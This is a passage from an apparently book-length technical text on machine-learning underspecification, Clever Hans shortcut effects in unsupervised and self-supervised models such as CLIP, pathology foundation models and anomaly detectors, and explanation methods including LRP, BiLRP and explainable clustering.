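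To find out whether large neural networks behave like this, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the same system many times, changing only the random seed. They checked that the copies did equally well on the usual test, then ran stress tests, which measure behaviour that the usual test doesn't. Fifty copies of an image classifier all scored close to 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Some other distortions produced much less variation. The copies' ordinary ImageNet scores did little to predict which of them would do well on distorted pictures.

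They also studied self-supervised learning, using five copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds. BERT learns by filling in words removed from unlabelled text. On a test of social stereotypes, the copies' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, design and training data. The researchers then trained 20 models from each copy, using labelled data, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but they relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees. The correlation between a model's tendency to link a profession with women and the real share of women in that profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models built on the same copy of BERT tended to resemble one another, so the pretraining seed probably mattered, although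 five copies is a small sample.

These results suggest that the models failed because the training data didn't determine their behaviour, whereas people usually suspect an irrelevant cue in the data. If such a cue helps to predict the training labels, training should lead every copy of a model to use it, and the copies should all fail in much the same way. (The next section describes such cues.) If the copies fail in different ways, the data didn't determine the behaviour, and a developer may be able to find a better copy without losing ordinary accuracy. This requires a stress test for that behaviour, so the developer has to think of the behaviour beforehand.

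*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) extends these findings with a network that learns to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One requires the brackets to nest properly, and the other requires only as many opening brackets as closing ones. The string ")(" passes the second rule but fails the first. A network that has learned either rule can get a perfect score on data like its training set, and only strings such as ")(" show which one it has learned.

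*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) applies the idea to medical imaging, where researchers often claim that a new model beats an old one. If two copies of the same model can differ significantly because their random seeds differ, a similar gap between two different models is weak evidence that one design is better. The paper adds this variation to an existing estimate of how often such claims are false. Its simulations show that researchers need stronger evidence to claim an improvement when the variation is included.

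Agreement between copies doesn't show that the objective and the data settle the result. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) illustrates this with trained language models given incomplete instructions. It tested them on programming tasks with details removed so that several interpretations were possible, and each model wrote ten programs per task. Depending on the model and the benchmark version, all ten programs behaved identically on 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete tasks from one collection. These programs followed a single interpretation, often the wrong one, and nothing in their matching behavior indicated that details were missing. Retrained networks could agree for a similar reason, since they share an architecture and a training method, and therefore much of their inductive bias. The same caution applies to the stability tests for clusters described earlier, because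 k-means would cut across the two parallel strips on almost every subsample.

Methods for explaining models can be underdetermined too. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds learn partly different features (discussed in a later section).

### Whether clusters are found or made

Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for groups that exist whether or not anybody classifies them, such as the chemical elements. An astronomer who clusters stars hopes to find natural kinds, but the groups she gets depend on which measurements, units, distance function and number of clusters she chooses. She could get any grouping she liked with a sufficiently contrived distance function, which suggests that the method creates the clusters.

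Once an analyst has made her choices, the result still depends on the data and can surprise her. Analysts mostly use a few simple distance measures, and colleagues would be suspicious of one that seemed chosen to support a favourite conclusion. Different groupings can also be correct answers to different questions. For example, a collection of photographs showing two breeds of cat and two breeds of dog has two groups by species and four by breed.

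A bolder view defines natural kinds as the groups that a clustering method would find under ideal conditions. Those conditions are hard to specify. An ideal distance measure would presumably put members of the same kind close together, but nobody can choose a measure for that reason without already knowing the kinds. Some real groups may also not show up in anything people can measure, or may take too long to find.

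Clustering plausibly suggests groups, and other evidence shows whether they matter. Cancer researchers, for example, cluster tumours by the activity of their genes and then compare how long the patients in each cluster survive. Because the clustering didn't use survival times, a clear difference is independent evidence that the groups are medically important. If there is no difference, the clusters may be an accident of the sample or reflect something real that doesn't affect survival.

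In the astronomer's case, the choice of k affects whether two stars end up in the same cluster, but not whether they formed in the same cloud.

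## Right results for the wrong reasons

Suppose an astronomer's clustering method groups stars because one faulty detector recorded them all, and those stars did form in the same cloud. The group is correct, but the method may no longer find it once someone repairs the detector.

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to solve arithmetic problems and tapped out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to small, unintended cues in the questioner's posture.

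A machine learning system can reach a correct result by relying on an irrelevant cue. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a supervised example from 2019, an image classifier that recognised horses almost perfectly because many of the horse pictures contained a copyright tag. The classifier's high accuracy did not reveal that it relied on the tag.

Systems trained without labels can also get right results for the wrong reasons. A network may represent two X-rays of the same disease similarly because both have the same kind of stamp in the corner. An anomaly detector may give a broken bottle a high score because of harmless specks around the break.

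Kauffmann and colleagues looked for both forms in the X-ray, ImageNet and factory experiments introduced earlier. They published the work as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. In the preprint's abstract, they claim to show "for the first time" that the effect is widespread in unsupervised learning. The abstract of the published article, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2025), omits that phrase and specifies that performance falls "under plausible dataset shifts or reweighting of different data subgroups". The preprint gives the detailed figures.

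### Text on chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment imitates the early months of the pandemic, when hospitals had few COVID-19 scans to share. The 2,597 older scans, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), were all taken at a single hospital by 2015, so they are all negative. The newer collection, on GitHub, a website for sharing code and data, had 342 positive and 193 negative scans from many sources. The test set contained 70 positive scans, all from GitHub, and 70 negative scans, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub.

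The accuracies of the classifier built on PubMedCLIP on positive and negative scans averaged 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly. On the GitHub scans it averaged 75.2%, and it labeled 40% of the negative ones positive.

The 88.6% is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that ignored the lungs and labeled every GitHub scan positive and every NIH scan negative would score 82.1%, getting all the positives and 45 of the 70 negatives right. That rule would score only 50% on the GitHub scans, so the classifier had learned something more than which collection a scan came from. The 40% is uncertain because it is only 10 scans out of 25, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%.

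To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that divides the similarity of two images among pairs of image regions. In the pairs of COVID-positive scans they show, the similarity came mostly from text-like annotations, not from the lungs. This affects the classifier directly, because its score for a new scan x can be written as

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) + θ

where Φ(x) is the representation of x, the xᵢ are the training scans, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant θ. A positive score means COVID-19. Each product Φ(x)·Φ(xᵢ) is the similarity of two scans, so if text makes them similar, text contributes to the diagnosis. The classifier treated annotations in the upper right corner, typical of the NIH scans, as evidence against COVID-19. The negative GitHub scans had different annotations, which helps to explain why it so often called them positive.

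PubMedCLIP inherited its sensitivity to text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

### Logos on trucks and people with fish

The ImageNet experiments compared CLIP with a supervised network and two networks that learn from pictures alone, SimCLR and Barlow Twins. Those two are trained to give similar representations to two versions of the same picture, altered by random cropping and colour changes.

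Some ImageNet pictures of garbage trucks have a text logo in the lower left corner. The researchers pasted a similar logo onto all 400 test pictures of trucks. For the fish, they kept only pictures with people, often anglers holding their catch, and reweighted the classes so that those with many such pictures didn't dominate. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Network | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
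|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

CLIP misclassified 18 more of the 400 pictures with the logo than without it. The kind of mistake is stronger evidence that CLIP was relying on the logo than the number of mistakes. With the logo added, 55.1% of CLIP's errors were other vehicles labeled as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other networks. According to the text of the preprint's supplement, CLIP did worst on these pictures, but the supplement's table shows it as second best, behind the supervised network. (The text also gives CLIP's original accuracy as 86.6%, while both tables give 85.0%.) A developer who rejected CLIP for reading logos and chose SimCLR would have had a less accurate classifier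 even on the pictures with logos.

The fish results are harder to interpret. SimCLR lost 3.6 points on pictures with people, but it did no better on pictures without them. Accuracy on all pictures is an average over those with and without people, so it couldn't be higher than both unless the reweighting had lowered the scores. A classifier that used people as a cue might also do worse when they were missing, but the supervised network, which mostly ignored people, also lost 4.3 points on pictures without them. Barlow Twins is a clearer case because it scored 5.5 points lower with people than without.

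The errors are again better evidence. When SimCLR and Barlow Twins misclassified pictures with people, more than 70% of the wrong labels were one of the six fish most often photographed with people, such as tench and coho salmon. For the supervised network, the share was 55.4%.

### Fine detail in factory photographs

The same research group had already found the effect in anomaly detection. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020) examined three kinds of detector on altered handwritten digits and on the factory photographs. The first is closely related to D2Neighbors. The second measures the difference between a picture and an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third measures distances between features from a pretrained network.

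Because the factory data set marks the defective pixels, the researchers could define

Clever Hans score = detection accuracy − explanation accuracy

Detection accuracy (AUROC) is the probability that a random defective item gets a higher anomaly score than a random faultless one. Explanation accuracy is the overlap between the defect and the pixels that contributed to the score. On bottles, the autoencoder's detection accuracy was 95.0% but its explanation accuracy was only about 26%, a gap reported as a Clever Hans score of 69.1. One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but its score came mainly from fine details near the rim. The autoencoder could redraw the contamination more easily than some of the normal patterns around it.

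A short calculation shows what goes wrong with the distance detector. In pictures with many thousands of pixels, a new picture is almost equally far from every stored one, so the smoothed minimum of the distances behaves much like their average. For N stored pictures xⱼ with average x̄,

(1/N) Σⱼ ‖x − xⱼ‖² = ‖x − x̄‖² + a constant

The detector therefore mostly measures how much a picture differs from the average picture. A plank's grain differs from the average across the whole picture, and in the study's example it contributed far more to the score than the small holes that were the real defect. More photographs of faultless planks would not help much, because they would barely change the average.

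As a remedy, the 2020 study put the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaged them. The combined detector was less accurate than the pretrained-network detector, but it had a lower Clever Hans score. The researchers expected this to make it more reliable on new data.

The later study tested detectors on data changed by the new resizing routine described earlier. It covered the five of 15 product categories on which D2Neighbors had done well. Part of the D2Neighbors score came from harmless fine detail, such as wood grain and individual toothbrush bristles. The new routine smoothed this detail away, which lowered every item's score and put more defective items below the threshold. These extra missed defects lowered the average F1 from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 for wood fell from 0.93 to 0.67, while the F1 for pills hardly changed. An engineer who knew about the change could reset the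 threshold.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector, extracts features from small patches of a picture and scores the picture by its most unusual patch. Its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Most of the drop came from toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64, perhaps because the smoothing made thin bent bristles too faint to detect.

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a change or subgroup that might expose a suspected cue. The results show that some of the cues matter, but not how often users will encounter these conditions. A factory might never change its resizing routine, and real photographs rarely all have the same logo.

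### Whether the method or the data is to blame

Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning these effects come more from inductive bias than from the data, whereas in supervised learning the usual cause is a misleading correlation in the data. In their view, each training method favours its own kind of cue.

If a truck has a company's name on its side and the caption mentions the company, reading the name helps CLIP match the image to the caption. A recognisable face helps in the same way.

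SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match two random crops of the same picture. If an angler stands in the middle of a photo of a fish, both crops will probably show part of him, and the network can match them without learning anything about the fish. A logo in the corner is often missing from one of the crops, so it is less useful for matching them. This would explain why these two networks ignored the logos that misled CLIP.

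A supervised network can learn to filter out fine detail that doesn't help it predict labels, but the distance detectors use a fixed formula that still counts that detail.

The argument is strongest for the distance detectors, where the cause is visible in the formula. The comparison between the image networks is less well controlled. All four have the same basic architecture, but CLIP learned from pictures and text collected from the internet, so its data as well as its objective may explain its sensitivity to text. The supervised network was trained on ImageNet's labels, which include these trucks and fish, so it had a clear advantage in learning to tell them apart.

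*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) provides evidence that CLIP's sensitivity to text in images depends on its training captions. About half the images in LAION-2B, a large public collection of images and captions, contain visible text, and about 30% of the words in the captions also appear in the images. When captions repeat this text, reading it helps a model match them to images. The researchers trained a series of CLIP models on subsets chosen by how much the captions repeated the text. Models easily became sensitive to text when their training captions repeated it, but they also became worse at connecting pictures with language more generally.

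*Position* (2026) examines how human supervision enters visual learning without labels through both the data and the training objective. CLIP's cue depends on people writing captions that repeat what a sign says, and the cue in the fish pictures depends partly on photographers placing anglers in the middle.

The X-ray result also depended on a misleading correlation of the kind common in supervised learning. PubMedCLIP made the text easy to use, but text helped the classifier only because every positive scan came from one collection and most negative scans came from the other. If both collections had contained the same mix of positive and negative scans, the annotation style would have helped little in predicting the disease.

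### Repairing the shared model

Kauffmann and colleagues repaired the unsupervised models instead of the classifiers built on them. In CLIP, they removed the feature maps (grids of numbers that the network computes from a picture) that responded most to text. Removing five raised the classifier's accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, and its accuracy on the original pictures was 85.2%. Removing 20 lowered the accuracy to 81.2% on both sets of pictures, so those maps must also have contained information useful for recognising trucks.

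For the factory detectors, the researchers added a filter that slightly blurs every picture, both in training and in use. With the new resizing routine, D2Neighbors then reached an F1 of 0.93 and PatchCore 0.96. Blurring could hide a very thin defect, but PatchCore's score on toothbrushes rose to 0.98, above its original 0.89. They report no repair for the X-ray classifier or the fish classifiers.

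They argue that repairing the shared model is better than repairing each classifier, because every application benefits and nobody has to repeat the work. But everyone who uses the shared model also has to accept the change. For example, the receipt-sorting company mentioned earlier wants a network that reads text. Even the truck classifier might benefit from reading text, since one of its eight classes is police vans, and many of those have "POLICE" written on the side.

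Whether a representation is a Clever Hans case therefore depends on the task. CLIP's response to text is essential for sorting receipts but irrelevant to whether a patient has COVID-19. Kauffmann and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that detecting people may be useful for many tasks. Their main concern with the fish pictures is that the networks suppress the features of the fish. A developer with suitable labels can train a classifier to ignore the text if the representation also contains the fish, but no classifier built on the representation can recover the features of the fish if they are missing.

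A representation may also contain an irrelevant cue that a particular classifier doesn't use. The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) warns against treating the presence of hospital or scanner information as proof that a model relies on it. It cites an experiment on UNI, a network for microscope images of tissue. When the experimenter filtered out information about the hospital, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579 (0.5 is chance). The AUROC for identifying disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961, so most of the information about disease didn't depend on the hospital.

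### Hospital differences in tissue images

The largest body of related evidence comes from microscope images of tissue. Many networks for these images learn by self-supervision, and developers build classifiers on these networks to identify cancers. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so the images contain traces of the hospital they came from.

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten such networks on 2,000 small images covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar representations and calculated

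robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

adding up the neighbours over all the images. An index below 1 means that the centre has more influence than the cancer type on which images the network treats as similar. Nine of the ten networks scored below 1. Virchow2 scored 1.2, and the lowest-scoring of the well-known ones, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

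The study also links this to wrong diagnoses. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the most common cancer type among its closest neighbours. If centres had no influence, about a fifth of the neighbours that caused the classifier's mistakes would have come from the same centre as the misclassified image. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest such neighbours did.

These findings are compatible with the experiment on UNI, which scored 0.88 on the index. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the similarities as they are, so the strongest differences between images dominate. A classifier with trained weights can give less weight to the differences between hospitals if those differences don't predict the disease in its training data.

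Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, extended the work to PathoROB, a public benchmark with 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* reproduces the finding that researchers could recover the medical centre of most images from the representations of all 20 networks tested. This isn't an independent replication of Kauffmann and colleagues' work, since the two teams share three members. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that, on a new measure, the rankings of 20 networks agreed closely across three benchmarks (correlation about 0.90). Some networks therefore seem consistently less sensitive to hospital differences than others.

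Learning without labels may still be an improvement on older methods. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve networks trained this way with ordinary image networks on eleven realistic kinds of image change. The networks trained without labels were consistently more robust and worked better on unfamiliar data, although making them larger brought diminishing returns.

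Researchers have also tried to make these networks more robust by fine-tuning them after pretraining. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) does this for ten of the networks. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses matched images of tissue that differ in stain or scanner but not in biology. These pairs supply the kind of extra information that can make hidden factors identifiable, as in the example of the disc under two lamps.

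### Other evidence on X-rays and language

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) studied another medical relative of CLIP, using chest X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can score well by recognising the drain, but it may then miss untreated patients. The AUROC was 0.840 on scans with drains and 0.812 on scans without. An earlier supervised network had a much larger gap on the same collection, scoring 0.940 and 0.770. Even the small difference is uncertain, because software had labelled the drains in patients without a collapsed lung. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five scans, three labelled as having no drain did show one.

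Networks trained with labels can respond to text on X-rays too. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found that one component of a network pretrained on ImageNet concentrated on a corner of the picture in 123 of 200 scans from the COVID-19 collection. When they replaced the text there with realistic tissue texture, the component gave the lungs about 1.5 times as much weight in those scans. But removing the component from a diagnostic network changed only 5% of its predictions, about equally often for scans with and without the problem. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the information about the text, but the result would look much the same if the diagnosis hardly depended on the text.

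A more direct test, and one closer to what Pfungst did with Hans, is to cover the lungs. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026), a study of clinical speech recordings, cites an experiment in which covering the lungs didn't affect how well certain networks classified COVID-19 scans, so those networks must have been using something outside the lungs. They had received further training on COVID-19 data, so we can't tell from the experiment whether pretraining or the later labels caused the problem.

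Kauffmann and colleagues experimented only on images, although they expect their methods to work on language models too. The effect may also occur in language, since the BERT-based pronoun models discussed in the previous section relied partly on gender stereotypes. A model that relies on a stereotype can match a pronoun to the right person in many sentences but to the wrong one in a sentence about a male nurse.

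The problem can also affect tools for studying language models. Natural language autoencoders describe a model's internal activity in words and then reconstruct the activity from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares a successful reconstruction to one of Hans's correct answers. The reconstruction shows that the output is right, but not how the system arrived at it.

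## How to inspect what an unsupervised model relies on

Researchers can test a suspected cue by editing an image, for example by pasting a logo onto a truck or covering a patient's lungs. To find cues they hadn't thought of, they trace the model's output back to whatever produced it.

An explanation of an output is an account of what in the input or the model's internal calculations produced it. Explainability is the degree to which people can get accurate, understandable explanations of a system. Accuracy and understandability can conflict. Nobody could learn much from a perfectly accurate printout of every multiplication in a neural network, while an explanation that is easy to understand, such as "the network responds to the lungs", may be false.

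Some explanations cover a single decision, such as why one bottle got a high anomaly score. Others describe how a whole model behaves, such as a detector reacting to any fine detail. Researchers often describe a whole model by combining many explanations of single decisions, but an average over a thousand bottles can hide a cue that affected only three.

A developer can either choose a model simple enough to serve as its own explanation or apply a separate explanation method to a complicated finished model. Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, favour the simple model, arguing that explanations added afterwards depend heavily on the model and give no direct insight into the data. But a factory that already runs a complicated detector needs an explanation of that detector, and a simpler detector might behave differently.

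### Dividing an anomaly score among the features

An attribution explains a model's output by dividing it among the parts of the input. The easiest case is a distance detector, which scores a new item by its squared distance from the nearest normal item. Suppose the new item has the measurements (3,1) and the nearest normal item has (0,0). The score is 3² + 1² = 10, of which the first feature contributes 9 and the second 1. This division is exact because the score is already a sum with one term for each feature.

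D2Neighbors, the factory detector, takes a smoothed minimum of the distances to many stored photographs, so its score isn't a simple sum. Kauffmann and colleagues explain it with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the score one step at a time. LRP first divides the score o(x) among the stored items:

Rⱼ = o(x) · exp(−γdⱼ) / Σₗ exp(−γdₗ)

Here dⱼ is the squared distance to stored item j, and a larger γ gives the nearest items a larger share. LRP then divides each Rⱼ among the features in proportion to each feature's squared difference from item j.

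Suppose the detector also stores the item (0,−1). Its squared distance from (3,1) is 3² + 2² = 13. With γ = 1/3, the smoothed minimum of 10 and 13 is about 11.1. The nearer item accounts for 73% of this, or 8.1, and the other for 3.0. The first feature gets 9/10 of the 8.1 and 9/13 of the 3.0, about 9.4 in total. The second feature gets the remaining 1.7.

In a neural network, LRP takes the same kind of step at every layer. If a unit reached a value of 10 by adding 6 from one input and 4 from another, LRP passes 60% of the unit's relevance to the first input and 40% to the second. In symbols,

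Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

where aⱼ is the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that LRP has already given to unit k. Each step only redistributes relevance, so the shares of the pixels add up to the output, apart from anything that goes to constants in the network.

This rule can produce very large shares when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's inputs are 100 and −99, its value is 1, and the two shares are 100 times and −99 times its relevance. Practical versions therefore give positive contributions extra weight. The user chooses how much, and different choices can produce different explanations of the same decision. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) describes LRP as approximating every calculation in the network by a linear one around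 a reference input. LRP's results therefore apply to one input at a time.

Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out that LRP needs only a single backward pass and no knowledge of the overall distribution of inputs. But it does need access to the model's internals, which for D2Neighbors include the stored photographs, so a customer who sees only the scores can't use it. Squaring also discards the sign of each difference, so the 9 in the first example doesn't indicate whether the measurement was too high or too low. LRP can show that a region raised the score, but an engineer has to judge whether that region is a crack or a reflection.

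### Dividing the same score among image frequencies

A map of pixels shows where in an image a score came from, but it doesn't distinguish a dark stain from the wood grain that runs through it. To make such distinctions, Kauffmann and colleagues divided the score among frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail.

The numbers 3 and 1 can again serve as an example if they are the amounts by which two neighbouring pixels are brighter than in the stored picture. Instead of listing the pixels separately, we can record what they share and how they contrast:

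shared brightness = (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83

contrast = (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41

The squares of these numbers are 8 and 2. They again add up to 10 because this is the same 45-degree rotation as in the disc example. So 8 of the 10 comes from the pair being brighter overall, and 2 from the difference between the two pixels.

The score can also be split into a table with one entry for each pair of pixel and frequency. Each entry is the product of the pixel's difference, the amount of that frequency's pattern present, and the pixel's value in the pattern (1/√2 or −1/√2).

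| | Shared brightness | Contrast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Second pixel | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The −1 appears because the second pixel is brighter than in the stored picture, which reduces its contrast with its neighbour.

For whole photographs, Kauffmann and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a picture as a weighted sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. They added a "virtual layer" that converts the picture into frequencies and straight back again. This leaves every score unchanged but lets LRP stop at the frequencies and divide the score among them. They averaged the results over all the defective test items to get a profile of the whole detector, which showed its reliance on fine detail.

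The division is exact because the detector squares the differences. Absolute differences would give 3 + 1 = 4 for the pixels but 2.83 + 1.41 = 4.24 after the rotation. The method also can't distinguish harmless fine detail, like wood grain, from a defect, like a bent toothbrush bristle.

### Which parts of two images match

Representation learning doesn't give a single image a score that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) could divide among its pixels. Researchers usually study the similarity of two representations, measured by their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding values. Similarity measures are hard to test directly because someone would have to give many pairs of images an exact similarity score.

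Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed BiLRP to explain these scores. Since a dot product multiplies something from one image by something from the other, they divide it among pairs of regions, one from each image. The formula is

BiLRP(x, x′) = Σₘ LRP(φₘ, x) ⊗ LRP(φₘ, x′)

where φₘ is the m-th unit of the representation. For each unit, the researcher uses LRP to make one relevance map for each image. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of the first map by every entry of the second. Adding up the results over all the units gives each pair of regions a score.

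Imagine two X-rays, each with two regions, a stamp and the lungs, and a representation with two units. In the first X-ray, unit 1 gets 3 from the stamp and 0 from the lungs, and unit 2 gets 0 and 2. In the second X-ray, unit 1 gets 2 from the stamp and 1 from the lungs, and unit 2 gets 0 and 1. The representations are therefore (3,2) and (3,1), and their similarity is 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 11. BiLRP gives the following division:

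| | Stamp in second X-ray | Lungs in second X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Stamp in first X-ray | 3 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 6 | 3 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 3 |
| Lungs in first X-ray | 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2 |

More than half of the similarity comes from the two stamps, and only 2 of the 11 come from comparing the lungs. The 3 in the upper right corner comes from a unit that responds both to the first stamp and to something in the second patient's lungs. A separate heat map for each image couldn't show which regions matched.

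Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity if the network consists of rectifier units (which output zero for negative totals) without constant terms. Many real networks have constant terms, so the sum may differ slightly from the similarity. The formula also greatly reduces computation. Passing relevance back through every pair of units in a layer of 10,000 would take 100 million calculations, while computing separate maps for the two images takes about 2 million if the representation has 100 units.

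BiLRP requires the network's weights, but no labels or record of where the images came from, so Kauffmann and colleagues could notice the shared text on X-rays without comparing hospitals. Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to scanned astronomical tables from historical documents to check what a specially built similarity measure was comparing.

The results can be hard to survey, though. A 224 by 224 picture has about 50,000 pixels, so two such pictures have about 2.5 billion pixel pairs, with one pixel from each. In practice, researchers combine pixels into patches and leave out the weakest connections. They also have to choose which images to compare, and a collection of 3,000 scans contains about 4.5 million pairs. If they never examine two scans with the same stamp, they won't find the stamp. Even a strong score between two stamps describes only the representation and doesn't show whether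 a classifier built on it uses the stamp.

### Why an item belongs to a cluster

K-means puts an item in the cluster with the nearest centre, so the distances partly explain the result. If an item has thousands of features, an analyst also wants to know which of them put it in that cluster rather than another.

Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, answer this by rewriting a finished k-means model as a neural network. They don't retrain anything, and the network assigns every item to the same cluster as before. To measure how well item x fits cluster c compared with another cluster k, they subtract one squared distance from the other:

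hₖ(x) = ‖x − μₖ‖² − ‖x − μ_c‖² = 2(μ_c − μₖ)·x + ‖μₖ‖² − ‖μ_c‖²

where μ_c and μₖ are the centres. The squares of x cancel, which leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. This is what one layer of a neural network computes. A second layer takes a smoothed minimum over all the other clusters, because an item belongs to c only if c beats every rival. LRP can then work backwards through the two layers, and most of the relevance goes to the comparison with the closest rival.

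Splitting the four corners of the rectangle discussed earlier into left and right clusters puts the centres at (0,1) and (3,1). The evidence that a point belongs on the left is then 9 − 6x₁, which does not depend on the vertical measurement. For the corner (0,0), the evidence is 9, but the simplest version of LRP attributes none of it to the features, because x₁ is zero and the whole 9 is in the constant. If the analyst instead measures from (1.5,0), the nearest point on the boundary between the clusters, the first feature receives all 9. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares the corner with an input of zeros, while the second compares it with a borderline case.

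Kauffmann and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits and on messages from 20 mailing lists. For a "3", the relevant areas were two gaps on the left that would turn it into an "8" if filled in. The message clusters seemed poor by the usual test, with a purity of only 45% against the original lists. However, the model had grouped two messages from different lists because both contained "evidence" and related words such as "court" and "warrant". This was a sensible reason to group them, but the low purity score would have led an analyst to reject the clusters.

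The method covers k-means and its extensions to learned representations. Kauffmann and colleagues left other types of clustering, such as hierarchical clustering, for later work. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022), which applies the method to stock market data, notes that each network tests one cluster against all the others, so an analyst needs one network per cluster. Each explanation also depends on the other clusters. Changing k, the number of clusters, can therefore change the explanation for an item even if it stays grouped with the same items, and no attribution can show that k was right.

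### Describing clusters with a small tree

Dasgupta and colleagues replace the clusters with simpler ones defined by a decision tree. Each branch compares one feature with a threshold, and each of the k endpoints is a cluster. An item's path through the tree completely explains its assignment, and the tree uses at most k − 1 features, no matter how many the data contain. For the four corners, one comparison is enough. Points with a horizontal measurement of at most 1.5 go left, and the rest go right.

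The tree can't always reproduce the original clusters, because each of its splits uses a single feature, while k-means boundaries can be diagonal. Researchers measure this loss with the "price of explainability". For k-means, this is the total squared distance from points to their cluster centers under the best tree, divided by the same total under the best unrestricted clustering. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that this ratio is never more than 4 for two clusters. For larger numbers of clusters k, they prove that some tree keeps the ratio to at most the order of k², and that for some data no tree can keep it below the order of log k.

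Later work has tightened these limits. *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) considers k-medians, a variant of k-means that adds up absolute differences, and chooses thresholds at random from those that separate the original centres. The expected cost is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1))

times the original, which is about 3.1 for five clusters. These are worst cases. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) reports that earlier experiments found a price close to 1 on several real data sets.

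Dasgupta and colleagues show that an ordinary decision tree trained with k-means clusters as its labels can group the data much worse than k-means did. Suppose 500 points lie near (−2,0), another 500 lie near (2,0), and two outliers lie far above them at (−2,v) and (2,v). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. A standard tree algorithm first separates the large groups, because that sorts the most labels correctly, but this split also separates the outliers. With only three endpoints, the tree must then put one outlier in a cluster with a large group, and the sum of squared distances from points to their cluster centers grows without limit as v increases.

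More flexible trees can match any k-means clustering exactly, but they are harder to read. *SpEx* (2025) describes this trade-off and calls the definition of explainability in clustering an open question. A short tree also helps only if its features mean something to the reader. For example, a threshold on a patient's age is informative, but a threshold on pixel 20,411 explains nothing even though it satisfies the formal definition.

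### Probes and sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far divide a number among parts of the input. A language model's answer often depends on things that are not in its input, such as the result of an intermediate calculation, so researchers also examine its internal activity. At every layer, the model computes a list of several thousand numbers for each token. It is hard to find out what these numbers represent.

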